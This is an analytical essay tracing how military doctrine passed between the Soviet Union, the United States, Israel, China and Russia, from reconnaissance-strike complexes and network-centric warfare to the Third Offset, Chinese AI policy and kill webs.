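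On the scale of four depths, the idea went slightly beyond published theory in the Soviet Union. In large exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1984, Soviet forces practised using the manoeuvre groups, defending against precision weapons and commanding the new complexes. But the army never bought the equipment in quantity or reorganised around it. Ogarkov had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over procurement, the war in Afghanistan and other matters, and he lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev's government then refused the large budget increases that the theory required.

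Soviet industry might have failed even with the money. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* recounts a conversation in which Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that American children played with computers before they started school. "Here, we don't even have computers in every office of the Defense Ministry," he said.

### Marshall's office reads the Soviets

American intelligence had most of the Soviet theory in translation. The CIA circulated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts had correctly described the reconnaissance-strike complex as a system linking sensors, command and long-range weapons. Yet Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* shows that these analysts forecast that new technology would only improve individual systems and that no combination of technologies would revolutionise war in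 the foreseeable future. Senior Pentagon officials drew a simpler lesson, that if these weapons worried Moscow, the United States should buy more of them.

Adamsky partly blames mirror-imaging for most analysts missing the Soviet writings' argument about war in general. They treated the writings as signs of new Soviet equipment, which is what they would have looked for at home. He also describes a "not invented here" attitude among American officers, who seldom studied Soviet ideas for anything they could use, although the Soviet army copied American ones without embarrassment.

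The main exception was the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon group of about a dozen people that Andrew Marshall had led since 1973. Marshall insisted that an American assessment of the military balance should include the best possible reconstruction of the Soviet assessment, using the scenarios and measures that Soviet planners would choose. He read Soviet texts himself instead of relying on intelligence summaries. He also paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés, whom the CIA had largely ignored as biased.

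In the foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), Marshall recalled that his office noticed the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. Because the Soviets seemed so concerned, the office concluded that it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing further in reconnaissance-strike complexes. Like the officials Adamsky criticises for arms-race reasoning, Marshall's office used the theory to put pressure on the Soviets before asking whether they were right.

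It asked that question in earnest at the end of the Cold War. In 1988 a working group that Marshall led with the economist Charles Wolf found that the Soviets had listed roughly the same important technologies as the Americans but had thought more systematically about their consequences. In late 1990 or early 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were correct, and Krepinevich's assessment of July 1992 concluded that they were. It also argued that a lead in concepts and organisation would matter more and last longer than a lead in technology, and it recommended experimental units and new career paths for innovative officers.

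Marshall's staff thought the Soviet name, "military-technical revolution", overemphasized technology, so they chose "Revolution in Military Affairs" (RMA), which was also a Soviet phrase.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition defeated Iraq by striking the full depth of Iraqi forces at once. American and Soviet specialists both recognised the Soviet theory in the campaign. The Americans can't have taken it from Krepinevich's assessment, which appeared a year later, and they had built the weapons for their own reasons. If Soviet thinking influenced the campaign, it did so through the AirLand Battle doctrine, which strongly resembled Soviet writing of the 1920s. The historian John Erickson joked that the old Soviet theorists would have been flattered enough to overlook the breach of copyright. Azar Gat, by contrast, stresses that American and NATO planners designed their doctrines around the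 new weapons while the Soviets were theorising, which looks more like parallel invention.

The United States clearly borrowed the Soviet idea after 1992, but selectively. Within a year five task forces were studying the RMA, and by the middle of the decade it dominated American debate about future war. As the idea spread, the debate lost Marshall's emphasis on concepts and organisation. The strategist Colin Gray observed that a "profoundly technological view" took over once the idea was widely shared. The United States therefore took the idea quickly to the second depth, published theory, but only partly to the third, because it found buying sensors and networks much easier than changing how officers commanded.

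### Theory, weapons and culture

Israel, the third country in Adamsky's comparison, used the weapons in battle before either superpower had deployed anything comparable. In summer 1982 the Israeli air force attacked Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley with drones, airborne radar, jamming and guided missiles, all sharing information in real time. According to Adamsky's *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, the air force destroyed nineteen missile batteries in two hours, then shot down more than twenty aircraft without losing any of its own. The rest of the armed forces regarded this as skilful improvisation and did not change their doctrine.

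| | Theory | Weapons | First large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | From the mid-1970s | Never in quantity | Exercises only, 1981–84 |
| United States | From the late 1980s | From the late 1970s | Gulf War, 1991 |
| Israel | From the 1990s | By 1982 | Bekaa Valley, 1982 |

Adamsky attributes the differences to strategic culture, a country's inherited habits of thinking about war. Soviet officers learned to see events as connected parts of a whole and expected history to move in leaps, and the General Staff had the authority and thousands of people to develop theories of war in general. American officers, in his account, broke problems into parts and looked for a technical solution to each. The separate services wrote most of the doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had little power to develop ideas for all of them. Israelis were informal, impatient with rules and proud of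 improvising, and they cared more about whether a solution worked than why it did.

Crosbie (2010), reviewing Adamsky's book, called its argument a form of cultural determinism. If American culture prevents people from thinking as the Soviets did, Marshall's office is hard to explain, since its members came from the same culture. Adamsky replies that a country can have several strategic cultures and that Marshall's staff deliberately suppressed the dominant one. This saves the argument, but an explanation that allows such exceptions can no longer predict much. Crosbie also objected that Adamsky never asks whether the Soviet theory was right. Without an answer, it remains possible that the Soviets were better at imagining future wars than at predicting them.

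The three cases aren't independent either, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2010) points out. The Soviets were reacting to the Americans, the Americans later read the Soviets, and the Israelis read both. This is Galton's problem again, and it makes three countries a weak basis for conclusions about national character.

Circumstances, rather than culture, could explain much of this pattern. The Soviets were the intended targets of the weapons and couldn't build them, so they had more reason to think hard about what the weapons might do than the Americans, who could build them. Israel needed to destroy a Syrian missile belt in the summer of 1982. Culture may still explain why the Americans took a decade to see the value of articles they had already translated.

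Israel's later borrowing shows what can go wrong at the first depth. In the mid-1990s an institute led by Brigadier General Shimon Naveh began teaching senior officers Soviet operational theory, AirLand Battle, and a good deal of postmodern philosophy and architecture. The institute met Marshall's team in 1997. The Israeli forces also borrowed network-centric warfare and "effects-based operations" from the Americans. The first holds that connected units can coordinate themselves, and the second aims to disrupt the enemy's whole system instead of destroying its forces piece by piece. A new concept of operations combined these ideas in April 2006.

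Some of it worked in the West Bank and Gaza, where small units, aircraft and intelligence agencies cut the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes or seconds. But when war with Hezbollah began that July, many senior officers were using the new vocabulary without understanding it, and some field commanders received orders they couldn't interpret. Adamsky argues that the war was not a fair test of the theory, because the armed forces had had the document for only a few months and followed it only in part. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also means that most of the army had copied little more than the foreign vocabulary.

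### What the network was supposed to do

The American version of the idea changed again in January 1998, when Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Chiefs' staff, published an article on network-centric warfare in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They took their model mainly from business. Companies that connected their shops, suppliers and warehouses had beaten rivals with similar goods. Cebrowski and Garstka expected a force that connected its units to have the same advantage, with its power coming more from the network than from any ship or aircraft on it.

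Cebrowski later ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, whose *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* set out the mechanism in four steps:

1. Units with good connections share more information.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same picture of the battle.
3. Units that see the same picture can cooperate without waiting for orders ("self-synchronisation"), and commanders can decide faster.
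4. The force becomes dramatically more effective.

Suppose a headland blocks a destroyer's view of an approaching aircraft that another ship can see. Without a network, the second ship's crew reports the aircraft to a headquarters, which warns the destroyer. If the ships are networked, the aircraft appears on the destroyer's screen, and its crew can fire using the other ship's data. The captain may not need an order, because he can also see that no one else is in a position to shoot.

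Cebrowski and Garstka supported the claim with Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from computing that a network's power grows with the square of the number of its members. Ten units can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the force roughly quadruples the possible connections. But it is an assumption that more connections produce more combat power. Twenty units that all report to each other may receive more messages than they can handle.

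The other steps are also conditional, since a shared picture helps only if it is accurate, and units coordinate themselves only if their commanders trust them to. Sinex, describing a study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, noted that the 1998 article had not specifically defined "speed of command" or "self-synchronization". Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marines raised a more fundamental objection in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He argued that Cebrowski and Garstka expected enemies to be so overmatched that they would have to submit, and that they supported this with business studies, although war doesn't work like business. The Office of Force Transformation itself described the four steps as a "working hypothesis".

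The Soviet complex and the American network have the same three components: sensors, people who decide, and weapons. That alone is weak evidence that the American idea came from the Soviet one, because anyone trying to hit moving targets at long range needs all three. The stronger evidence is that Cebrowski and Garstka presented their idea as part of the "revolutions in military affairs", a Soviet phrase that had come to them through Marshall's office.

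Cebrowski differed from the Soviets over who should use the connections. Ogarkov's theorists expected automation to tighten central control, while Cebrowski expected decisions to move down to junior leaders along with the information.

According to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, network-centric warfare dominated American military thinking and shaped both the purchase of warships such as the Littoral Combat Ship and the army's Future Combat Systems, a programme the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

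### What China and Russia made of it

Chinese officers studied the 1991 Gulf War with some alarm because Iraq's army had much in common with their own. Kim's *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* traces the PLA's present approach to their conclusion that the American advantage came more from connecting satellites, command posts and weapons than from the quality of any one aircraft or bomb. In 1993 the leadership told the PLA to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. China's 2002 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "informationization", often translated as informatization, which means organising forces around information and the networks that carry it.

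*Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm 2020) describes the argument that followed among PLA writers, which produced a theory of war between "systems of systems". Each side's sensors, communications, headquarters and weapons form one large system, and a side wins by keeping its own system working while breaking the enemy's. The PLA would first hack, jam or bomb the networks that connect the enemy's forces, then use long-range precision weapons against ships, aircraft and bases that could no longer help one another. If the paralysis were complete enough, the PLA might not need to destroy many of them.

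China fielded precise ballistic missiles and modern air defences, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test. It later added an anti-ship ballistic missile with a range of roughly 1,500 kilometres. Americans call such weapons "anti-access" systems because they threaten the carriers and bases that the United States would need for a war near China.

Chinese writers took both vocabulary and theory from the Americans, including Boyd's OODA loop and the concept of "parallel warfare", which means striking many parts of an enemy's system at the same time. But they use the ideas differently. Dahm contrasts an American focus on making attacks more lethal with a Chinese focus on controlling information, and Kim describes a Chinese force designed to undermine the American one instead of mirroring it.

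The PLA therefore both emulated and countered the Americans, building its own networks while treating the American network as its most important target. Its commands, budgets and weapons changed, so the transfer reached the third depth, organisation and equipment. It has not reached the fourth depth in war. Some of the ideas may have come from Soviet writing instead. The PLA developed using Soviet manuals, and Soviet theorists were writing about attacks on command posts and automated networks long before 1991. An American phrase in a Chinese article shows where the writer found the wording, but the idea may have come from either source.

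Russia's case is odder because Russian officers were reading an American version of their own theory. Ogarkov admired how tightly the coalition coordinated its attack in 1991. In a study the US Department of Defense has since released, American analysts found that post-Soviet officers still believed in the revolution their predecessors had announced. These officers now thought superiority in it came from better reconnaissance, communications and command systems. Russian writers later also adopted Cebrowski's term, translating it almost piece by piece as *setetsentricheskaya voina*.

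For years Russian military theorists could do little more than write. Adamsky judged that post-Soviet military theory was as sophisticated as ever but that the economy was quite inadequate to support it. The 2008 reforms began to change the military's organisation, and in October 2015 Russia first used its Kalibr long-range cruise missiles in combat, against targets in Syria, more than thirty years after Soviet troops had rehearsed the concept. Until then, Russia had gained little from the transfer beyond published theory, which it had possessed all along.

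### What Iraq showed the copiers

In the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, a fairly small force took Baghdad in about three weeks. The Office of Force Transformation presented the campaign as evidence for its theory of network warfare, but others who examined the fighting found that the network had contributed less than the result suggested.

U.S. Naval Institute's *Maneuver Warfare* (2004), an account of the Marines' 2003 advance in Iraq, reports that digital links greatly helped senior commanders strike Iraqi forces ahead of the troops. Further forward, distances were too great and roads too crowded for central control, so battalions fought largely on their own. It concludes that networks would have limited value in ground war until they reached rifle companies and patrols. The largest Iraqi counterattack came on 3 April, at a bridge over the Euphrates. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology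 Failed in Iraq* (2004) uses that attack as its main example of sensors and networks falling far short of expectations. The American battalion there had almost no warning, and it won with tanks and training.

Defeating the Iraqi army also didn't end the war. Armed Forces Journal's *The NCW Illusion* blamed the coalition's focus on seizing territory while bypassing Iraqi soldiers, many of whom disappeared into the population as the insurgency spread. The journalist Noah Shachtman, in an article reproduced in DMZ Hawaii's *The Critical Networks Are Social*, accepted that networks had helped to destroy the regimes in Iraq and Afghanistan. But he argued that a small, well-connected force had too few people to patrol markets, find informants and repair sewage plants.

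Iraqi insurgents used mobile phones and the internet to organise roadside bombings. The retired army officer Ralph Peters told a conference that they had sometimes practised network-centric warfare better than the Americans, according to Route Fifty's *Critics take shots at net-centric warfare planning* (2005). The insurgents had reached the fourth depth without any doctrine, and probably without copying anyone, since civilians everywhere were using the same tools. Garstka and his co-authors, who invented the concept of network-centric warfare, had warned in 1999 that the same technology could make weak adversaries formidable, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*.

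Israel's planners drew on the American campaign in Iraq before most of these problems were well understood. In 2006 they fought an enemy that hid among civilians and offered few of the targets that a reconnaissance-strike complex needs. The lesson about occupation applies less directly to China's plans for fighting American ships and aircraft, but it would matter if the PLA landed on Taiwan, where it would have to control about 23 million people.

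In 2003 American front-line battalions kept fighting and winning with poor connections and little information from higher headquarters. This casts doubt on the Chinese theory of system confrontation, which uncritically accepts the claims of network-centric warfare and so assumes that American forces will collapse if they lose their network. An attack on the network might paralyse them less than PLA writers expect.

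The Iraqi army was weak, though, and American forces have since come to rely much more on satellites and shared data. Kim warns that every connection the Pentagon adds gives an enemy something else to attack, which is why the Pentagon now wants "kill webs" that keep working after losing some of their parts.

The PLA has also built a network, so its forces face the same risk of being cut off from headquarters. Dahm reports that its theorists hope to solve this by writing orders into the plan beforehand, so that isolated units and autonomous machines would still have instructions to follow. American battalions in 2003 relied instead on commanders to use their own judgment when the plan no longer fitted.

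## How China read the Third Offset

The Third Offset that Chinese officers studied was an American response to missiles and networks that China had built to counter US forces after the Gulf War. By 2014 Chinese forces could strike ships and air bases at long range, and Russia had improved its long-range weapons too. On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US Secretary of Defense, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative to restore the American lead, and the strategy behind it became known as the Third Offset. Hagel wrote that month in Defense One (2014) that Russia and China were funding programmes "tailored to blunt" the American edge.

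An offset makes up for an enemy's advantage without matching it. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the size of the Soviet army, and from the 1970s it relied on stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth aircraft, described both episodes in a talk that went online in January 2014. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) reports that Robert Work, who became US deputy secretary of defense that May, got the idea of a third offset from watching the recording.

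Work, a retired Marine artillery colonel, had spent years at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Shortly before he arrived, CSBA had run war games with Andrew Marshall's office against an imaginary opponent that resembled a rising China. In January 2014 Work and a colleague, Shawn Brimley, warned that robots, sensors and commercial technology might set off "a new military-technical revolution", the Soviet theorists' phrase.

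In September 2016 Work named five areas of effort, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). The examples come from Cheung and Mahnken (2018), in *The Gathering Pacific Storm*, a collection on Chinese and American military technology:

- **Learning machines** would sift data for early warning of an attack.
- **Human-machine collaboration** would help people decide. One example is a helmet that combines data from several systems for a fighter pilot.
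- **Assisted human operations** would give soldiers equipment that makes them more effective, such as a powered suit.
- **Human-machine combat teaming** would pair crews with robots, as when an Apache helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone.
- **Networked weapons with some autonomy** would keep working under jamming. Engineers were adapting one small bomb to reach its target without satellite navigation.

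Work's September list described the weapons as "autonomous", but a list from NDU Press (2016) a few days later described them as "semi-autonomous". That difference may determine whether a person chooses the target, so foreign readers could reach opposite conclusions about human control depending on which list they saw.

The strategy was loosely defined in other ways too. Some of its leaders didn't mind which technologies it used so long as they served a new way of fighting. According to a transcript in Small Wars Journal, Work told allies that the plural "offset strategies" was perhaps more accurate. Officials insisted that it was more than a technology strategy, but a 2018 NDU Press article described it as substantially a technology strategy, with a focus on autonomy and AI. The working groups behind it wound down in 2017, and many of its ideas passed into the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

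### Trap, hoax or real bid

Fan Gaoyue had been chief specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science before he retired as a senior colonel. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, explained the Chinese debate to American readers. Chinese publications had carried hundreds of papers on the subject since 2014, and he found three interpretations in them:

- It was a trap. Washington wanted to draw China and Russia into an arms race on terms that favoured the United States.
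- It was a hoax. Washington was hiding its weaknesses behind an impressive plan.
- It was a real bid for superiority. Washington meant to strengthen its technological lead and protect itself and its allies.

Each reading implies a different policy. A government that suspects a trap should refuse to race, one that suspects a hoax can carry on as before, and one that thinks the plan is real must compete or find a way to counter it.

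Soviet history makes the trap interpretation more reasonable. Marshall's office had once recommended weapons partly because they worried Moscow. Thomas Mahnken, in Cheung and Mahnken, writes that American leaders revealed their stealth aircraft partly so that the Soviets would spend time and money countering them. A CSBA blueprint for a new offset, which Fan cites at length, proposed to impose costs on rivals in the same way. Fan wrote that China had studied the earlier offsets and would not "follow the track of the overturned cart". Still, the record that Gentile and colleagues assembled shows that American officials were frightened of losing their lead. Some of them thought Chinese spying would defeat the effort, and one recalled that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in the car with us". The Third Offset could have been both a sincere attempt to stay ahead and a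 way to make China spend heavily.

Those who suspected a hoax could point to Hagel's own warning that automatic budget cuts might take nearly a trillion dollars from American defence over ten years. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, found similar doubts in an early article by Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at Chinese air force colleges. They noted that the strategy would need broad support in Washington because of its cost, and that technology spreads so easily that keeping a lead is difficult. Ye Jianjun, writing in the journal of a research institute that belongs to China's intelligence service, dismissed the initiative as "Cold War thinking".

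Some readers were more interested in how the weapons would work. Three researchers at a state missile company argued that the strategy depended on precision weapons, which depended on electronic warfare. They thought Russia's jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the Americans to make their systems more intelligent. This is a fair account of the reasoning behind Work's jam-resistant weapons, and it explains them better than calling the strategy a trap or a hoax does.

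Fan himself thought the strategy expressed American anxiety about relative economic decline, a changing world order, Chinese confidence and Russian assertiveness. He doubted that it would work as well as its predecessors, because China's economy was already about two-thirds the size of America's, whereas he put the Soviet economy at half. He also warned that treating a partner as a target might turn it into an adversary. But he estimated that China lagged behind the United States in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors.

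Fan's classification is useful but weak as evidence. He supported it with two Chinese journals from 2015 and didn't count how many writers held each view. He was also a retired officer writing in English for a project with US Army funding, which gave him some reason to sound calm. Tai Ming Cheung describes the official Chinese attitude as wait-and-see, with work on asymmetric weapons continuing.

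Fan predicted the same policy, in which China would decline to match the United States weapon for weapon and would develop the technologies it needed most. He expected these to be probably in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, and did not list AI.

### What 140 articles show

Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) examines references to the United States in Chinese writing more systematically. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. He reviewed them all, then used software to count words and identify which ones appeared next to "USA".

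In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described the rapid progress of American software that helped managers and commanders make decisions, and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". Few articles followed for a quarter of a century. The number began to rise in 2015 and 2016, after Hagel's announcement, and many of the articles from 2016 onwards examined foreign armed forces.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. "USA" is among the 20 most frequent words in the collection and appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Russia is the second most frequently named country. Phrases such as "the US proposes" and "the US publishes" are common, which suggests that Chinese authors were following American documents closely. Zeng concludes that they use the United States as both a yardstick and a model.

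In a line that Zeng quotes as typical, two authors wrote in 2020 that the US military had proposed the Third Offset in 2016, with AI as its key technology. They also credited the military with a national AI research plan, a roadmap for unmanned systems that ran from 2009, and several new concepts, including swarms. But Hagel had announced the offset in 2014, and the research plan came from the White House. The two authors had treated documents written by different people in different years as one coordinated programme, much as Soviet theorists had treated the Pentagon's separate weapons projects around 1980.

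Nearly all the articles urged China to hurry, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and a good deal of imagination would be useless or even harmful, and might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

Zeng's numbers are good evidence about what specialists read and whom they compared China with. Most of the authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. He says their articles are open publications that do not state the PLA's official position, and that people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiasts.

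The search terms also miss articles whose titles contain only the usual Chinese phrase for "intelligentized warfare", because that phrase includes the word for "intelligent" but not the word for "military". The missing articles include much of the PLA's own theory, which may rely less on American examples than surveys of military AI do.

Frequent mentions of the United States don't prove imitation, either. Fifty articles never name it, and a few long surveys of American programmes could account for a large share of the mentions. The American armed forces publish more than most, so Chinese articles about tanks or logistics might name them just as often, but Zeng did not make that comparison. The rise after 2014 also coincided with a worldwide boom in AI research and, from 2017, with Xi's instruction to speed up intelligentization, which gave military academics a reason to write about AI.

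### The effect of AlphaGo

The most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles is about the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Go allows too many sequences of moves for a computer to check them all, so the program had learned to judge which moves were promising. Military readers saw a resemblance to command, since a general can't work through every option either.

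Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that article with two colleagues, concluding that the technique could transform military decision-making. In another article, Hu argued that intelligentization differed from earlier kinds of modernisation. He wrote that a force could catch up in mechanisation by buying equipment and in information networks by taking its time, but that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

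A commentary from the Joint Staff Department, which serves China's top military command, carries more weight. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution, the department cited AlphaGo's victory in a "human-machine war" as proof of AI's potential in command, war-gaming and decision support, and called on the PLA to speed up work on intelligent command systems. AlphaGo's victory is still several steps from a working command system. Unlike any battle, Go has fixed rules and lets both players see the whole board.

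AlphaGo probably did more than Hagel's speech to settle the argument in China, although it was a civilian program and not part of American doctrine. The Third Offset was mostly plans, which a sceptic could call a hoax, but AlphaGo was the kind of public demonstration that, in Horowitz's theory, starts the spread of an innovation.

### Did Beijing copy the White House?

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars). Most of the plan was civilian, but it also promised AI for military command, war-gaming and equipment.

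Two months later, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania suggested that the drafters of China's AI plan had all but copied American work. In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, Allen and Kania (2017) compared the plan with three reports that the Obama administration had issued in late 2016. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, cooperation between companies and the state, a trained workforce, and measures to address AI's risks and its effects on jobs. Allen and Kania added that many specific policies matched as well.

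The four shared aims are weak evidence because almost any government that wanted to promote AI would choose them, and Allen and Kania gave no example of a peculiar American choice or phrase that reappeared in the Chinese text. They were also writing to persuade Washington to carry out its own reports, and the charge of copying helped their case. The chronology complicates it:

| Date | Outside China | In China |
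|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | | The state's 863 research programme begins to support AI |
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the Defense Innovation Initiative | |
| May 2015 | | "Made in China 2025" promotes robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| April–May 2016 | | A five-year robotics plan and a three-year AI plan |
| August 2016 | | A national science plan gives priority to big data and robotics |
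| October 2016 | The White House issues its first AI reports | |
| July 2017 | | The national AI plan |

The Wilson Center (2017) describes the April 2016 robotics plan, which set five-year technology targets. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), published two months after Kania's article with Allen, lists the other plans from 2015 and 2016. China therefore had a policy of promoting AI before the White House published its reports.

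Domestic politics explains much of the plan's form. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) translated it in full and placed it in the tradition of Chinese central planning. Rogier Creemers compared it to a child's list for Santa Claus, with some items included only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought it had been shaped by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and would gain a new office to promote AI. The drafters also had Chinese problems in mind, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. Laskai's *Beijing's AI Strategy* found that the plan offered a broad vision but little concrete detail, which does not suggest careful copying of another country's policies.

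American influence is easier to see in the plan's timing and rank. Zeng found several Chinese authors who took the White House reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. According to the Hoover Institution essay, early American steps seem to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind, and AlphaGo helped bring about strong state support. The targets also grew, from an AI industry worth billions of yuan by 2018 in the May 2016 plan to one worth a trillion by 2030 in the July 2017 plan, though the later deadline accounts for some of the difference. Most likely, China would have had a national AI plan anyway, and the American reports and AlphaGo made it come sooner and with higher targets.

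If Beijing did copy the reports, it copied policies that Washington was not carrying out. By the time Allen and Kania wrote, the Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's funding for AI research by 10 per cent, to $175 million, and more than 70 of the 100 posts in the White House science office were empty.

### The imitation agencies

The case that China copied American organisations is stronger than the case that it copied the Third Offset itself. In *Chinese and Russian Defense Innovation, with American Characteristics?*, Bendett and Kania (2018) wrote of "knockoffs" of two Pentagon bodies, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx). DARPA pays for research that is too risky for the armed services. DIUx, which opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, was meant to bring commercial technology into the armed forces quickly.

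Russia founded its version of DARPA, the Foundation for Advanced Studies, in 2012, so the Third Offset can't have inspired it. China's equivalent, Liu Guozhi's Science and Technology Commission, also has older origins. The PLA's reformers created it by promoting an existing commission within the General Armaments Department. They may have had DARPA in mind when they raised its status, but a large armed force needs a body to fund long-term research in any case.

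The resemblance to DIUx is much closer. In March 2018 Liu's commission set up a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, to find commercial technology for the armed forces, with AI among its priorities. Three years earlier the Americans had also posted a small team to their main technology hub and expected it to work faster than the normal system. Bendett and Kania don't quote a Chinese official who names DIUx as the model, but the solution is fairly specific, and emulation is the best explanation.

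The Shenzhen group probably adapted DIUx, because it faced a different obstacle. American officials have to win over companies that can refuse them, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested. Chinese companies have far less room to refuse publicly, but according to Cheung and Mahnken, monopolies and a divided bureaucracy hold back China's defence industry. A Chinese DIUx would therefore spend less effort on persuading engineers and more on getting newcomers past the state-owned firms.

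The PLA has also taken up prize contests, which DARPA had used since 2004 to encourage work on driverless cars. The army held one for unmanned ground vehicles in 2016, and in 2018 the air force announced another for drone swarms, open to universities, private companies and hobbyists. The winners' technology would get priority in later air force projects.

Much of this is part of "military-civil fusion", the national policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The Hoover essay traces the policy to China's long experience of mobilising resources and its close study of American success. On the scale of four depths, the agencies and contests show that the borrowing reached organisation and equipment, but not that the PLA gets good technology from them.

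### Asymmetric aims, similar technology

Fan's forecast of asymmetric responses holds up well for weapons. Chinese engineers put much of their effort into drone swarms, which could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences for a fraction of the carrier's cost. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed such an attack. By May 2018, a state-owned electronics company had tested groups of 67, then 119, then 200 drones, though the number of drones is weak evidence of how much they decide for themselves. Chinese scientists also built a quiet underwater glider that might help to find submarines.

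The forecast was less accurate on AI. Fan expected China to avoid competing where the Americans were strong, but within months its government had promised to lead the world in AI, the technology at the centre of the Third Offset. Kania thought China might be starting a major shift from attacking American weaknesses to competing to innovate. Zeng found journal authors more intent on catching up than on overtaking. The two accounts differ partly because Kania relied more on official plans and senior officers.

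Fan was cautious because of what had happened to the Soviet economy. AI may have seemed safer economically, since civilian demand would let the government join the race without spending as heavily as Moscow had.

Chinese theorists also took up American vocabulary. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* notes that they write about "algorithmic warfare", a phrase close to Work's own, and "human-machine collaboration". But they expect the machines to improve centralised command, whereas CSBA's analysts thought the United States might gain an advantage by leaving more decisions to subordinates. Kania predicted this kind of adaptation.

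In 2019 Work turned the idea of an offset around. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), which he wrote with his former aide Greg Grant, argues that China had been running an offset strategy of its own since the 1990s. Work and Grant divided it into three phases. The PLA would first compete from a position of inferiority, then reach rough parity in guided weapons and networks, and finally become superior and push American forces far out into the Pacific. They identified five lines of effort:

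1. Stealing technology and drawing on civilian industry.
2. Breaking the networks that connect American forces.
3. Striking first with long-range missiles.
4. Keeping some weapons secret until a war.
5. Leading the world in AI and using it for military advantage.

There is good evidence for parts of this. Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, and Work pointed out in an interview, *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), that China consistently tries to build weapons that outrange American ones. But Work and Grant admitted that Chinese strategists don't describe their aims in this way, and that hindsight helped them see the phases. They had fitted twenty years of Chinese decisions to an American category that Work himself had done most to popularise. AI was a late addition to the list.

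The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* asked whether China was trying to offset American capabilities or replicate them. For a time China could do both. But Work and Grant left out China's stealth fighters and aircraft carriers, which are expensive versions of what the Americans already have. A country that wanted only to keep the US Navy away from its coast would have little need for its own carriers.

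## From American kill chains to Chinese kill webs

A kill chain is the sequence of steps a force takes to find and strike a target. In the American version, the force finds a possible target, fixes its position and identity, tracks it, chooses a weapon and a moment, attacks, and assesses the damage. General John Jumper of the US Air Force introduced the term "kill chain". American planners later developed the "kill web", which offers several ways to complete the sequence. Chinese military researchers use both terms and credit the United States with them, so this borrowing is easier to trace than Beijing's response to the Third Offset, which AlphaGo and bureaucratic rivalry also influenced.

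In a PLA kill chain, a patrol aircraft might pick up a warship on radar. A satellite image shows that it is an American destroyer, a drone follows it, a headquarters assigns it to a missile battery on the coast, and the battery fires. If the Americans shoot down the drone, the headquarters knows only where the destroyer was, and a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in half an hour. In a kill web, another drone or a submarine could take over the tracking and pass the position to the same battery or to a bomber. A "kill mesh" has so many possible combinations of sensors and weapons that software has to choose among them.

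### What Chinese researchers took

Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026) collected a large body of fairly recent Chinese writing to study how its authors use these ideas. The researchers work at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy. Many of the Chinese authors worked for the armed forces or civilian government institutes, and almost half of the articles acknowledged government or military funding.

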